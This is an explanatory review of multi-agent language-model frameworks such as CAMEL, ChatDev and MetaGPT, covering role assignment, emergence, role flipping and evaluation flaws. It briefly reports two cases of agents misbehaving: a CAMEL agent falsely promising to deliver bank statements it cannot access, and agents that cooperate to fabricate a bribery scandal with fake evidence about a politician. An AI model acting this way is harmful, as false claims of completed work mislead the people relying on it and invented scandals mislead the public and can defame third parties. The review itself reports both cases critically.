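# Emergent cooperation and role specialisation in multi-agent language-model frameworks

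## What agent frameworks, roles and cooperation are

A multi-agent framework is software that runs several language models on one task, gives each its own instructions, and passes messages between them. Researchers and companies have built such frameworks since 2023. CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen are among the best known. In CAMEL, two models hold a conversation; ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company; and AutoGen is a toolkit for building conversations among agents. Users often report that the agents cooperate and divide the work among themselves, much as a human team would. Whether that description is accurate depends on how the agents got their roles and whether any of them had a reason not to cooperate.

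### From language model to agent

A language model takes in a text and continues it. It keeps nothing between calls, so in a conversation another program must send it the whole earlier exchange with each new question. It also cannot open files or run code by itself. An agent is a language model combined with a program that supplies these missing abilities. Engineers call that program the harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus the harness. At a workshop in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

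Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program that crashes. The harness combines the standing instructions, the request, a list of available tools and the history, which is still empty, into one text and passes it to the model. The model might respond with a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs them, adds the result to the history and calls the model again with the longer text. This cycle repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of a tool request, or until the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into smaller steps: the agent retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons, plans, selects an action, receives the tool's output and writes the episode back to memory.

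Two agents that run on the same model with the same tools differ only in the text the harness sends them and in the randomness in how the model picks words. If one acts as a tester and the other as a programmer, this is because their standing instructions differ or their histories have diverged.

Definitions of "agent" vary. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, relays a stricter one from Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic. They call a system a workflow if its designer fixes in advance which model runs when, and an agent only if the model directs its own process and tool use. By that standard, some of the "agents" in the simulated software companies are steps in a workflow. Most of the literature on frameworks uses "agent" for both, so a claim about what agents did may concern a system in which the programmer made all the decisions.

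### What a framework adds

A system with more than one agent needs rules for how messages travel, who acts next, what the agents can all read and when to stop. Microsoft's *Group Chat*, a documentation page for the company's Agent Framework, gives an example with two agents, a researcher and a writer. The writer's standing instructions include "Compose clear, structured answers using any notes provided." Text that states an agent's job in this way is called a role prompt. A short function sets the turn order by dividing the current round number by the number of participants and using the remainder to pick the next speaker, so the two agents alternate. The conversation serves as shared memory, and a stopping rule ends it once it contains four messages.

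A developer can instead replace the function with an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns turns or work to the other agents. Some frameworks have no orchestrator and let agents pass work to each other directly, and many combine the two arrangements.

Computer scientists studied multi-agent systems for decades before language models, and some of them are suspicious of these designs. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) reports a concern that many systems now sold as multi-agent lack the autonomy and social interaction that the older field meant by the term. Microsoft's two-agent example supports this concern, at least for the simplest designs, because neither the researcher nor the writer decides when to speak or when the job is finished.

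### Cooperation and coordination

Coordination means making actions fit together. When a phone call drops, both callers want to resume it, but they can spoil the attempt by ringing back at the same moment, so one needs to ring while the other waits. Cooperation means acting to raise the group's result. In a shared flat, everybody prefers a clean kitchen, but each person would be a little better off leaving the washing-up to the others. The kitchen is the clearer example of cooperation because whoever washes up gives something up to benefit the group.

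Reports on agent teams often fail to distinguish willingness to cooperate from ability to coordinate. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when agents with conflicting interests fail to work together, they may be bad at it or they may be successfully pursuing their own gain. When all agents want the same thing, the failure can only come from poor coordination. Van Duijn and colleagues draw here on a 2025 benchmark by Agashe and colleagues, in which language-model agents played games with a single score for the whole team. In Overcooked, a kitchen game that shows every player the whole board, the agents could match or beat programs trained specially for it. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand except their own and have to work out what a partner's hint means, the best agent reached about half the maximum score. These results show that agents with identical aims can still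 fail to work together, but the scores don't indicate what current models can do, because the best Hanabi agent used GPT-4-turbo, which is several generations old.

A team of agents that share one goal and finish their task has coordinated, but its success isn't evidence that any agent would give something up for the group, because none of them stood to gain by holding back.

### Where roles come from

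A designer can assign a role before the run by writing a role prompt or giving one agent a tool that the others lack. Bădică and colleagues find that CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev all use fixed profiles of this sort, written by people.

An agent can also choose its own role if its instructions tell it to examine the task and decide what job to do. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, a 2026 paper that favours such self-organisation, describes a role as a function that the task activates. It argues that fixed roles impose a human limitation on language models, because a human architect has to retrain to become an analyst, while a model can switch without retraining.

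Agents that start out identical can also develop different roles. Small chance differences in the first few messages become part of the history and affect later replies, so one agent may end up reviewing what another writes although nobody mentioned reviewing.

Only some of these cases are "emergent". A workable test is whether the agents differ in what they do in a lasting way that no prompt or code specified. A difference that lasts for only one message is noise, and a lasting one that follows from the designer's instructions is an assigned role. Roles that agents pick on request do not clearly pass the test. The agents were told to take roles, even if they could choose which, and if they switch with every new task the difference may not last long enough to count.

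It makes more sense to apply the test to a particular behaviour than to a whole system. AgentVerse, a framework that recruits "expert" agents for a task, gives them roles and follows a fixed four-stage procedure. But its agents volunteered help to one another and conformed when others criticised them. Van Duijn and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat role-based and emergent interaction as ends of a spectrum.

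The test also does not account for the model's training. In Project Sid, researchers placed up to 1,000 agents in the game world Minecraft, and some became farmers, miners or guards without a script. van Duijn and colleagues caution that the models' training text contains many descriptions of such trades, so the agents may have recalled a division of labour instead of working one out. A recalled role can pass the test because nothing written for the run assigned it. Passing therefore shows that the designer did not assign the role, but leaves open whether interaction among the agents produced it.

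### Two examples

Microsoft also documents a version of its group chat in which a coordinator agent picks the next speaker. The coordinator's instructions contain the line "Start with Researcher to gather information", and the next line assigns the final answer to the writer. A transcript would probably show the agents working in that order, with the coordinator deciding when to hand over from one to the other. Someone who read only the transcript might well think the agents had organised themselves. The roles fail the test because the prompt specified this pattern.

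In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different language models in a group chat and gave them a project to plan, usually a food-delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The standing instructions told each agent only its own nickname and those of the others. Two other models coded all 13,786 messages from 208 runs for behaviour such as leading, agreeing or going into technical detail, which gave each agent a profile. Cosine similarity between profiles, which equals 1 when two profiles have the same proportions, averaged 0.56 in the mixed group and 0.85 in a group of eight copies of one model.

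Nobody assigned these differences, and El Kandoussi used two controls to argue that the group brought them out. With an empty prompt, the profiles in the mixed group became nearly uniform (0.89), so mixing models is not enough by itself to produce the differences. When each model worked alone, only 4.2% of messages showed any of the coded traits, against 64.3% in the group. This second control is weaker than it looks, because a model working alone has nobody to lead or agree with. A bigger problem is that using seven different models was a design decision. In the group of identical agents, where differences could come only from interaction or chance, the profiles stayed much closer together.

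The mixed group meets a strict definition of emergent roles, since no prompt or code named a role. But the behaviour the study measured looks more like seven conversational styles than a division of labour, and El Kandoussi did not examine whether the plans were any good. Small details of the prompt also changed the result. Similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77 when the agents saw real model names instead of neutral nicknames.

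The study's most role-like finding, though a smaller one, is that agents sometimes covered for a model that was out of service. This eighth model in the chat returned an error notice at every turn. Over the 21 baseline runs, the other agents remarked on its absence eight times, took over its work twice and redistributed its tasks three times. The takeovers and redistributions were few, but the agents made them without being instructed to.

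### Fixed and changing roles in current frameworks

Early frameworks mostly fixed roles in advance. Qi and colleagues compare a selection of twelve frameworks and classify them by whether roles are set before or during the run. All four frameworks from 2023 set roles beforehand, while seven of the eight from 2024 to 2026 set them during the run.

A role that changes during a run can still be assigned rather than emergent. The survey's category of "dynamic" allocation includes systems that recruit specialists from a ready-made pool as well as systems that learn to specialise. Qi and colleagues add that many current systems change roles by rules of thumb and do not learn when specialisation is needed or when an extra agent only adds noise. Sources also apply the label differently. The survey counts AutoGen as dynamic, whereas *Roles with Rails* (2026) lists it with CAMEL and MetaGPT among systems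 that generally keep the set of roles fixed within a run or rely on the developer to break the task down. Both can be right, because turns and tasks may shift at run time among agents whose roles a developer defined beforehand.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and the missing explanation

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides terms for discussing why a pattern of behaviour might last. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) use it to sort the research on language-model agents in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A player is anyone or anything that makes a choice in the situation, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a given player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The dropped phone call has two obvious equilibria,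 in each of which one caller rings back and the other waits, and the definition does not determine which one the callers will reach. An equilibrium can also be unpleasant. If nobody in a shared flat washes up, and one person's effort would barely make a difference, nobody gains by starting.

In a common-interest game, every player gets the same payoff from each outcome. The phone call is a common-interest game if both callers care only about getting back to their conversation, but the kitchen is not.

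The payoffs in an agent framework are hard to identify. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that Qi and colleagues compare are labelled "cooperative"; the exception is a bargaining game. Hao and colleagues describe cooperative systems by a formula that combines the players' payoffs into one figure for the group, and place CAMEL, MetaGPT and AutoGen in that class without writing out the payoffs for any of them. They acknowledge that current systems rest on heuristics and lack a strict mathematical basis. An agent in the role of a software tester is not paid and loses nothing if the product fails. Its payoff could be the goal in its role prompt, whatever its training rewarded, or the interest of the person who runs the system, and these may differ.

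Agents may not act on payoffs even when the prompt states them. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 scenarios of environmental policy. In 12 of these, the payoffs favoured choices that were good for each player but bad for the group. Agents given short descriptions of their characters' motives almost never arrived at that outcome, even when the prompt included the full payoff table. With the table but no descriptions, two Qwen models arrived at it in 65 to 90% of cases, while a Llama and a Mistral model still did not. Removing the descriptions did not make the models reliably follow their own interests, however. In the scenarios where environmentally friendly choices were the equilibrium, it cut the larger Qwen model's success in reaching an equilibrium from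 96.1% to 16.6%. These were small open models, and the effect may differ in size in the models that companies now deploy. Still, a payoff table is part of the text the model continues, just as the role prompt is, and has no built-in priority over it.

Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *COOP²* that most evaluations score the finished task and infer cooperation from success. A team can succeed through one agent's effort or fail despite a good deal of useful cooperation, and the score does not distinguish these cases from success through cooperation or failure without it.

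A reported division of labour can last for different reasons. If code fixes the turn order, the order lasts as long as the code does. If the division rests on role prompts alone, it lasts while the models keep following them, perhaps for only a few dozen messages. Among agents that are free to act differently and good at seeing what they would gain by it, the division would survive only if it were an equilibrium. A transcript of a successful run can look the same in all of these cases, and reports of cooperation in the frameworks rarely state which one applies.

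## CAMEL and two agents told to cooperate

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether a second model could replace the person who normally steers a chatbot through a long task. That person has to know what to ask for next, so someone who knows nothing about trading would struggle to direct a chatbot that is writing trading software. In CAMEL, one copy of a model gives the instructions and another carries them out. The paper includes the full prompts, so readers can check how much of the agents' cooperation they specify in advance.

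### From an idea to a conversation

A human starts a run by supplying an idea and two roles. In the main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate agent, the task specifier, is prompted to be creative and to turn the idea into a specific task within a word limit. In the example, the task became building a bot that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trades on the results.

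The framework then sends the other two agents their standing instructions. The stock trader becomes the "AI user", which plans the work and gives instructions. The Python programmer becomes the "AI assistant", which responds with solutions. The trader first tells the programmer to install the Python libraries needed for sentiment analysis and trading. The programmer names three libraries, gives the commands to install them and asks for the next request. The trader asks it to import the libraries, and the programmer writes the code.

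Li and colleagues describe this loop with three formulas. Let Mₜ be all the pairs of instructions and solutions up to step t. The user agent U reads them and writes a new instruction, Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ). The assistant agent A reads the same pairs plus the new instruction and writes a solution, Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁). The framework then adds the new pair to the record, so Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}. The strict alternation between the two agents is therefore part of the program.

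### What the prompts fix

Li and colleagues call their technique inception prompting, after the film *Inception*, in which thieves plant an idea in someone's mind. People write only the initial prompts, and the agents then prompt each other.

The assistant's prompt names both roles and continues, "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The next sentence, "We share a common interest in collaborating to successfully complete a task," also appears in the AI user's prompt. Each prompt is written in the partner's voice, so "I" in the programmer's instructions means the stock trader.

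The remaining rules are mostly about form. The AI user must give one instruction at a time, either with an input that supplies context or with the words "Input: None", and must not ask questions. The assistant must begin each reply with "Solution:", be specific, and end with "Next request." If it cannot carry out an instruction for physical, moral or legal reasons, or because it lacks the ability, it must decline and explain why. Only the AI user can declare the task finished, by replying with a fixed marker and nothing else.

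These rules settle who leads and who does the work, leaving the agents little to negotiate. The line about a common interest describes a common-interest game and gives the agents a stated motive to cooperate, although no score or reward depended on the outcome. Since neither agent had a rival goal, the conversations don't test their willingness to cooperate.

The prompts leave the content of the work open. Nobody told the trader to start with the libraries or told the programmer which ones to pick, and the model also had to judge when the task was complete. gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind both agents, did this planning itself. Li and colleagues call the cooperation "autonomous", which is accurate in the sense that no human intervened during the conversation. The set-up can't support the stronger claim that the agents arrived at their partnership by themselves.

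The job titles may matter less than which agent gives the instructions. The stock trader's first concern was installing Python libraries, which is more typical of a programmer. Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a clearer case in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, where they used CAMEL to write a dice game with a "Python Programmer" instructing a "Game Developer". The programmer asked for the libraries needed to build a graphical interface, and the game developer wrote the Python code. The division of labour in this transcript followed the positions of user and assistant, and the expertise named in the prompts made little difference, though one transcript can't show that job titles never matter.

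Li and colleagues also had a model choose the roles so that they could produce conversations in bulk. It listed 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and ten tasks for each pairing, which gave the 25,000 conversations in their AI Society dataset. The roles were still assigned, because each agent received its role before it wrote anything.

### Four ways the conversations failed

The agents did not always keep to the arrangement. Li and colleagues report four main problems:

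- **Role flipping:** the assistant started giving instructions, and the user followed them.
- **Repeated instructions:** the assistant restated the instruction without doing anything about it.
- **Flake replies:** the assistant announced "I will..." and left it at that.
- **Endless loops:** the agents kept thanking each other or saying goodbye. Some even remarked that they were stuck, and carried on.

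Several lines of the prompt are meant to prevent failures. One bans the agents from swapping roles, another demands a specific "Solution:" to prevent vague replies, and the finishing marker lets the AI user end the conversation instead of continuing to exchange goodbyes. Li and colleagues' code also ends a conversation if the assistant gives an instruction, if the user gives none for three rounds, or if either agent reaches the model's limit on text length. It caps every conversation at 40 messages, partly to save money, since the cost grows with the square of the length.

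Some failures got past these rules. *Under the Surface* (2024), a study of flaws in text generated by language models, reproduces an AI Society conversation in which an accountant instructs an actor to retrieve three months of bank statements. The actor's reply starts with the required "Solution:", promises to retrieve the statements and provide them securely, and asks for the next request. The agents could only exchange text, so no statements arrived. The reply followed the format rule but was still the kind of empty promise the rule was meant to prevent.

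An assistant that can't do what its partner asks may also make something up. In another of Zhuge and colleagues' examples, which they present as a warning about misuse, a CAMEL agent asked for scandals about a hypothetical politician called John. Its partner invented a bribery scheme, documents to prove it and a quotation from a political analyst. Zhuge and colleagues used the original inception prompts, which told the assistant to decline immoral or impossible requests, but the two agents still cooperated smoothly on a story that could mislead people.

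### Why role flipping matters

Role flipping suggests that only the prompts held the roles in place. At the start, the two agents differ only in their role prompts. If the programmer had a tool for running code and the trader did not, or if each gained by doing its own job, an agent that strayed from its prompt would still have a reason to return to its role. CAMEL's agents had no such reason, so nothing kept an agent in its role once the model stopped following the prompt, and its partner was usually no better at keeping to its own role.

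An agent's earlier messages could also help keep it in its role, since a model that has just written five instructions may well write a sixth. If this effect were strong, flips should become rarer as a conversation goes on. *Under the Surface* found the opposite by searching the AI Society conversations for user messages containing "Solution:" and assistant messages containing "Instruction:". Flips rarely occurred in the first six messages, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole dataset. Part of that gap exists because longer conversations offer more chances for a flip, but this doesn't explain why flips were so rare in the opening messages.

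Role flips often followed a confused message. About 26% of the conversations included a message in neither prescribed form, such as an apology or empty praise. Flips occurred in 8.22% of these conversations, compared with 2.94% overall, and where a conversation contained both, the stray message came before the flip in 88.8% of cases. In the conversation between the accountant and the actor, for example, the accountant apologised for a supposed error and asked the actor to repeat the last instruction. It then repeated the actor's previous solution almost word for word as its own, and the actor replied "Next request, please." Both agents were now behaving as assistants, and neither was giving instructions. This looks more like a model copying recent text than an agent taking control.

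The overall flip rate of 2.94% is probably too low. Every flip counted came from the AI user. CAMEL's code cut off conversations in which the assistant gave an instruction, so the flips that Li and colleagues mainly worried about would seldom have reached the dataset at full length. Still, the low rate suggests that a firmly worded prompt can usually keep two agents in their roles for about a dozen messages.

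Later models have had the same difficulty, some far more often. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate as customers and sellers over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. They used GPT-4o to detect cases in which one agent dropped its identity and took on its partner's. Depending on the model, this happened in 5 to 70% of completed conversations, beginning on average at turn 7.6. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64 and 73% even when its prompt stressed that it represented only the customer. The rate for GPT-5, the newest model in the study, ranged from 2 to 10% across the three kinds of deal.

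Unlike CAMEL's agents, the agents in these negotiations did not share a goal. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested consultations between a doctor and a patient, which are closer to CAMEL's setup. Most models kept their roles throughout these consultations, but Gemini 2.5 models lost them in 15 to 18% of cases and a small Llama model in 30%.

Requiring each agent to state its role in every message helped most in the negotiations. This reduced the rate to 9% among the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test the change on the Gemini models, which included the one with the highest rate. Still, the improvement is consistent with the explanation that a role lasts as long as the text in front of the model keeps it prominent.

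### Did two agents do better than one?

Li and colleagues also tested whether the conversations led to better answers. They took 100 random tasks from AI Society and 100 from a similar dataset of programming tasks. GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the agents, condensed each CAMEL conversation into a single solution, and Li and colleagues compared this with one reply from gpt-3.5-turbo. People cast 453 votes on the AI Society tasks without knowing which answer was which, and GPT-4 judged both sets of tasks.

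| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL better | Single reply better | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | People | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Programming | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

These 2023 figures are for a model that is long out of date, and even for that model they don't isolate the effect of cooperation. A CAMEL conversation could run to 40 messages and averaged 14.4 in the dataset, so the assistant had on average about seven turns on a task that the single model had to finish in one. A single agent told to keep improving its answer might have gained as much.

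GPT-4 also rewrote only the CAMEL side. Li and colleagues did this for practical reasons: GPT-4 could take in a longer conversation, and a summary hid the "Solution:" and "Next request" labels that would have identified CAMEL's answer. But a stronger model can also tidy the conversation, fill gaps and correct mistakes while summarising it. The evaluation did not give one gpt-3.5-turbo agent the same number of turns and pass both results through GPT-4, which would have been a fairer test. It also did not include two agents talking without roles, which would be needed to find out whether the roles themselves helped.

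GPT-4 may also be a biased judge of text that it rewrote itself. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and found that GPT-4 in particular favoured its own output. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 almost always chose the longer of two answers when they differed greatly in length, although the longer answers may have been better. These biases vary between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

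The human votes suggest that this bias did not create CAMEL's lead. Leaving out draws, people chose CAMEL 88% of the time, while GPT-4 chose it only 76% of the time. However, the people were also reading GPT-4's summaries, so we can't tell from their votes how much the two agents contributed and how much the summariser added.

### What became of CAMEL

Li and colleagues also trained a small LLaMA model on the AI Society conversations and their other datasets. Its success rate on a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each, rose from 10.5% to 14.0%. According to a testimonial from the software project Valory on CAMEL's *We are Building A HuggingFace-like Community for Multi-agent systems*, the 25,000 conversations later went into the training data of OpenHermes and Microsoft's Phi model.

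By August 2026, CAMEL had grown well beyond two-agent conversations. Its code repository describes it as an open-source community of more than 100 researchers looking for the "scaling laws of agents", meaning regularities in how agents behave as their numbers grow, and advertises simulations of up to a million agents. The projects it lists as built with CAMEL include ChatDev, which reuses inception prompting for its simulated software company. The repository still offers the stock trader and the Python programmer as a demonstration.

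## ChatDev and MetaGPT as simulated software companies

In ChatDev and MetaGPT, two simulated software companies from 2023, agents with titles such as chief executive, architect and tester turn a short request into a program. Both development teams tested what happens when roles are removed, which Li and colleagues did not do for CAMEL. Each team also compared the two systems and found its own far better.

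### ChatDev's chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into design, coding and testing, and each phase starts only when the previous one has finished. Design is a single subtask. Coding has two subtasks, writing the program and filling in whatever is still missing. Testing also has two, a review in which agents read the code and a system test in which the framework runs it and passes on any error messages. Qian and colleagues call the fixed sequence of these five subtasks the chat chain.

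Each subtask in ChatDev is a conversation between an instructor agent, which states the requirements, and an assistant agent, which proposes a solution. Prompts modelled on CAMEL's keep one agent instructing and the other assisting, while their job titles change from one subtask to the next. In design, for example, a chief executive talks to a chief technology officer, and in review, a reviewer talks to a programmer. *Think-on-Process* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts seven roles in ChatDev, including a chief product officer and a designer.

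A subtask ends when two revisions have left the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. The code may stop changing because the agents agree or because they have run out of ideas.

Both agents in a phase can read their whole conversation so far, but the framework passes only the solutions on to later phases. Phase i + 1 opens with τ(M¹), …, τ(Mⁱ) and a fixed new prompt, where Mʲ is the full conversation of phase j and τ is the step that extracts its solution. The programmer might learn that the design pair chose a desktop program, but not why. This keeps the text short enough for the model, but any detail left out of the solutions is lost.

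ChatDev also has a step in which the assistant asks the instructor for details before it answers, such as the exact name of a software library and the part of it that the program needs. The assistant writes its solution only after the instructor replies. Qian and colleagues call this "communicative dehallucination", because it is meant to stop the model from inventing things, and they use it in code completion, review and testing. They describe it as a deliberate role reversal. ChatDev thus permits the role flipping that CAMEL banned, but only for these questions, and the agents return to their usual roles once the instructor has answered.

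Both agents run on the same model, so the instructor often has no more information about a library than the assistant does. The step may help mainly because it makes the model settle one detail at a time.

### MetaGPT's documents and message pool

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) worry that free conversation between agents will lead to idle chatter, such as a product manager and an architect asking each other about lunch. They instead use standardised operating procedures, the written routines that specify what each employee of a company should produce and in what form. MetaGPT turns such a routine into a series of prompts, and its agents exchange documents and diagrams instead of talking.

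The simulated company has five roles:

- **Product manager:** writes a requirements document with goals, descriptions of what users want and a list of features.
- **Architect:** turns this into a technical design that lists the files, the data structures and the ways in which the parts connect.
- **Project manager:** breaks the design into tasks.
- **Engineer:** writes the code.
- **QA engineer:** writes tests to check its quality.

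Each role prompt contains a name, a goal and some constraints. The agents also have different tools. The product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code, so these roles depend on more than prompts, unlike CAMEL's. An architect that strayed from its prompt could write code but could not run it.

The agents publish their documents to a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work only when all of them have arrived. The architect, for instance, waits for the requirements document and can ignore what the QA engineer publishes. Each document triggers the next job, so the work proceeds in order without an orchestrator. The designers decided which documents each role depends on.

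The engineer also writes small tests for its code, runs them, and compares any errors with the requirements and the design. It then revises the code and tries again, up to three times.

As van Duijn and colleagues put it, both systems "hard-wire" their organisation, so none of these roles are emergent. The agents do decide what goes into the designs, the code and the reviews.

### One request in both systems

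Suppose a user types "Create a snake game", one of Hong and colleagues' test tasks. In ChatDev, the chief executive and the chief technology officer might settle on a desktop game in Python. The programmer writes a first version based on that decision. During completion, the instructor might point out that the function for placing food is empty, and the assistant could ask which library should draw the board. The reviewer then reads the code and might notice that the snake can reverse into its own body. Finally, the framework runs the game, and the tester might well report a missing module, the most common error at this stage in Qian and colleagues' tests (45.76% of errors). The programmer fixes it, and the conversation ends when further revisions change nothing.

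If MetaGPT were asked for a snake game, the product manager would publish a document stating that players want to see their score and comparing the game with its competitors. The architect would divide the program into files for the snake, the food and the display. The project manager would make each file a task, and the engineer would write and test them. If the design left out what happens when the snake hits a wall, the engineer would have to guess, because the procedure has no step for asking the architect.

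The example that Hong and colleagues print in full shows how an error could pass from one agent to the next. The user asks for an app for drawing images, but the product manager's document describes a tool that displays the colour values of any point on the screen. The architect designs that tool and, under the heading for anything unclear, writes, "The requirement is clear to me." The engineer then writes a colour picker, yet the finished product in the paper is a drawing app. Hong and colleagues may have mixed up documents from two runs. If the product manager did change the request, however, the later agents had little chance of noticing, since each worked from the previous agent's document.

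Qian and colleagues report that ChatDev's agents often added features the user had not requested, such as a graphical interface or harder levels in a game. This is the best candidate in either paper for behaviour that went beyond the instructions. But the programmer's role prompt included a preference for graphical interfaces, so at least that feature came from the designers.

### What the roles contributed

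To find out how much the roles matter, Qian and colleagues removed them from the agents' standing instructions. They scored the resulting programs on completeness (the share without placeholder code), executability (the share that compile and run) and consistency (the similarity between a language model's embeddings of the request and the code). They multiplied the three to get a quality score.

| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Reported quality |
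|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |
| Without the asking step | 0.4700 | 0.8400 | 0.7983 | 0.3094 |
| Without role prompts | 0.5400 | 0.5800 | 0.7385 | 0.2212 |

Removing the roles lowered quality more than any other change Qian and colleagues made to the complete chain. The reported quality for that row, 0.2212, is slightly wrong, because the three component scores multiply to about 0.231. The row without the asking step has a similar error, with a product of about 0.315, but the paper's other rows multiply out correctly. With the corrected figure, removing the roles reduces quality by 41% instead of 44%, which is still the largest drop.

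The cause of the fall is harder to establish, because the role prompts did more than divide the work. Without the preference for graphical interfaces, the programmer wrote programs that ran only in a text window, and the reviewer gave vaguer feedback when it was no longer described as a "careful reviewer for bug detection". Both phrases describe what makes a good program or review, and a single agent could follow the same advice, so the ablation mixes the effect of having different roles with the effect of having better instructions.

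Qian and colleagues' other results suggest that the instructions account for a good part of the role prompts' effect. When they stopped the full system after the first draft of the code, 77% of programs ran. Completion, review and testing raised this to 88%. Without role prompts, only 58% ran even after those stages. Since the later stages added just 11 percentage points with roles, worse reviewing alone can hardly explain a loss of 30. Either the first drafts were already much worse without the role prompts, or the later conversations damaged them.

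The ablation also left much of the division of labour in place, since the chain still paired an instructor with an assistant in each subtask and sent the code through review and testing. A cleaner experiment would move all the advice from the role prompts into one shared prompt and leave the rest of the system unchanged. If the quality recovered, the advice would have mattered more than the separate roles.

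Hong and colleagues added MetaGPT's roles one at a time. People rated the resulting programs from 1 (complete failure) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections each one needed.

| Agents | Cost | Human corrections | Executability (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer and product manager | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager and architect | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
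| Engineer, product manager and project manager | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The architect and the project manager did little for executability separately, but together they raised it from 2.0 to 4.0. One would hope to see this pattern in a real division of labour, where one agent's work makes another's more useful. But the averages cover only two tasks, so one lucky program could produce the pattern. Every added role also brought another planning document and more computation. One agent that wrote all the documents in turn might have done just as well, but Hong and colleagues did not test this. The lone engineer may also have been at a disadvantage, since its job in MetaGPT is to write code from a design and it had no design to work from.

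MetaGPT's benchmark results are mainly of historical interest. With GPT-4 it solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and 87.7% of MBPP, a set of 427 basic Python tasks. Hong and colleagues presented both scores as records and compared the first with OpenAI's figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone. But in their own runs, GPT-4 alone averaged 81.2% on HumanEval once they extracted the code properly from its replies. They also report that letting the engineer run its code added 4.2 percentage points, so without that step MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone. The company structure seems to have contributed very little here, as expected for problems that need only one short function.

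HumanEval is no longer useful for comparing good systems. *MetaGen* (2026) describes a system that invents roles to suit each question. The system scored 95.1% on HumanEval, and still reached 92.1% with a fixed set of roles.

The order of the steps may matter as much as the roles. Lin and colleagues had a model propose a sequence of phases for each program, which ChatDev then carried out. They collected the sequences that most often led to working code, derived a general process from them, and added a written description of it to the model's prompt. With GPT-3.5, the success rate, which counted any program that compiled, rose from 30% to 67% for games and from 18% to 46% for educational software. The 14 phases of the process matched those the researchers had explained to the model at the start, so the agents did not invent the process themselves.

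### Why the two papers disagree

Qian and colleagues and Hong and colleagues each ran the other team's system alongside their own.

| | Qian and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SRDD, a set of 1,200 software requests | 7 of the 70 tasks in SoftwareDev |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | Probably GPT-4 |
| Main measure | Product of three automatic scores (0–1) | Human rating (1–4) |
| ChatDev | 0.3953 | 2.25 |
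| MetaGPT | 0.1523 | 3.75 |

The ChatDev team built SRDD, a dataset of short software descriptions that a language model generated and people then refined. The MetaGPT team built SoftwareDev, which contains games, data tools and similar projects. Hong and colleagues' task-by-task scores cover seven tasks, a very small sample. MetaGPT averaged 3.9 and ChatDev 2.1, and the two tied on one task, a program for displaying spreadsheets.

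The choice of model probably hurt MetaGPT in Qian and colleagues' test. In a five-task experiment by Hong and colleagues, switching from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 lowered MetaGPT's rating from 3.8 to 2.8 and cut its time from 553 seconds to 75. MetaGPT took 541 seconds per program in their main comparison, which suggests that it used GPT-4 there. A system that depends on long, correctly formatted documents may suffer more from a weak model than one that works through short conversations.

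The measures also assess different qualities. A snake game that opens a window and responds to the keys, but whose snake never grows, would do well on Qian and colleagues' scores because it runs and has no placeholders. On Hong and colleagues' scale it would get about a 2, the score for a program that runs but is imperfect. ChatDev's results in the two papers are therefore compatible, since its programs may usually have run without doing quite what the user wanted. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, call ChatDev's kind of measure superficial for similar reasons.

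MetaGPT's results are harder to reconcile. Only 41% of its programs ran in Qian and colleagues' test, while Hong and colleagues report nearly flawless ones. Different measures can't explain a gap this large, so it must come from the model, the tasks or the way each team set up its rival's software.

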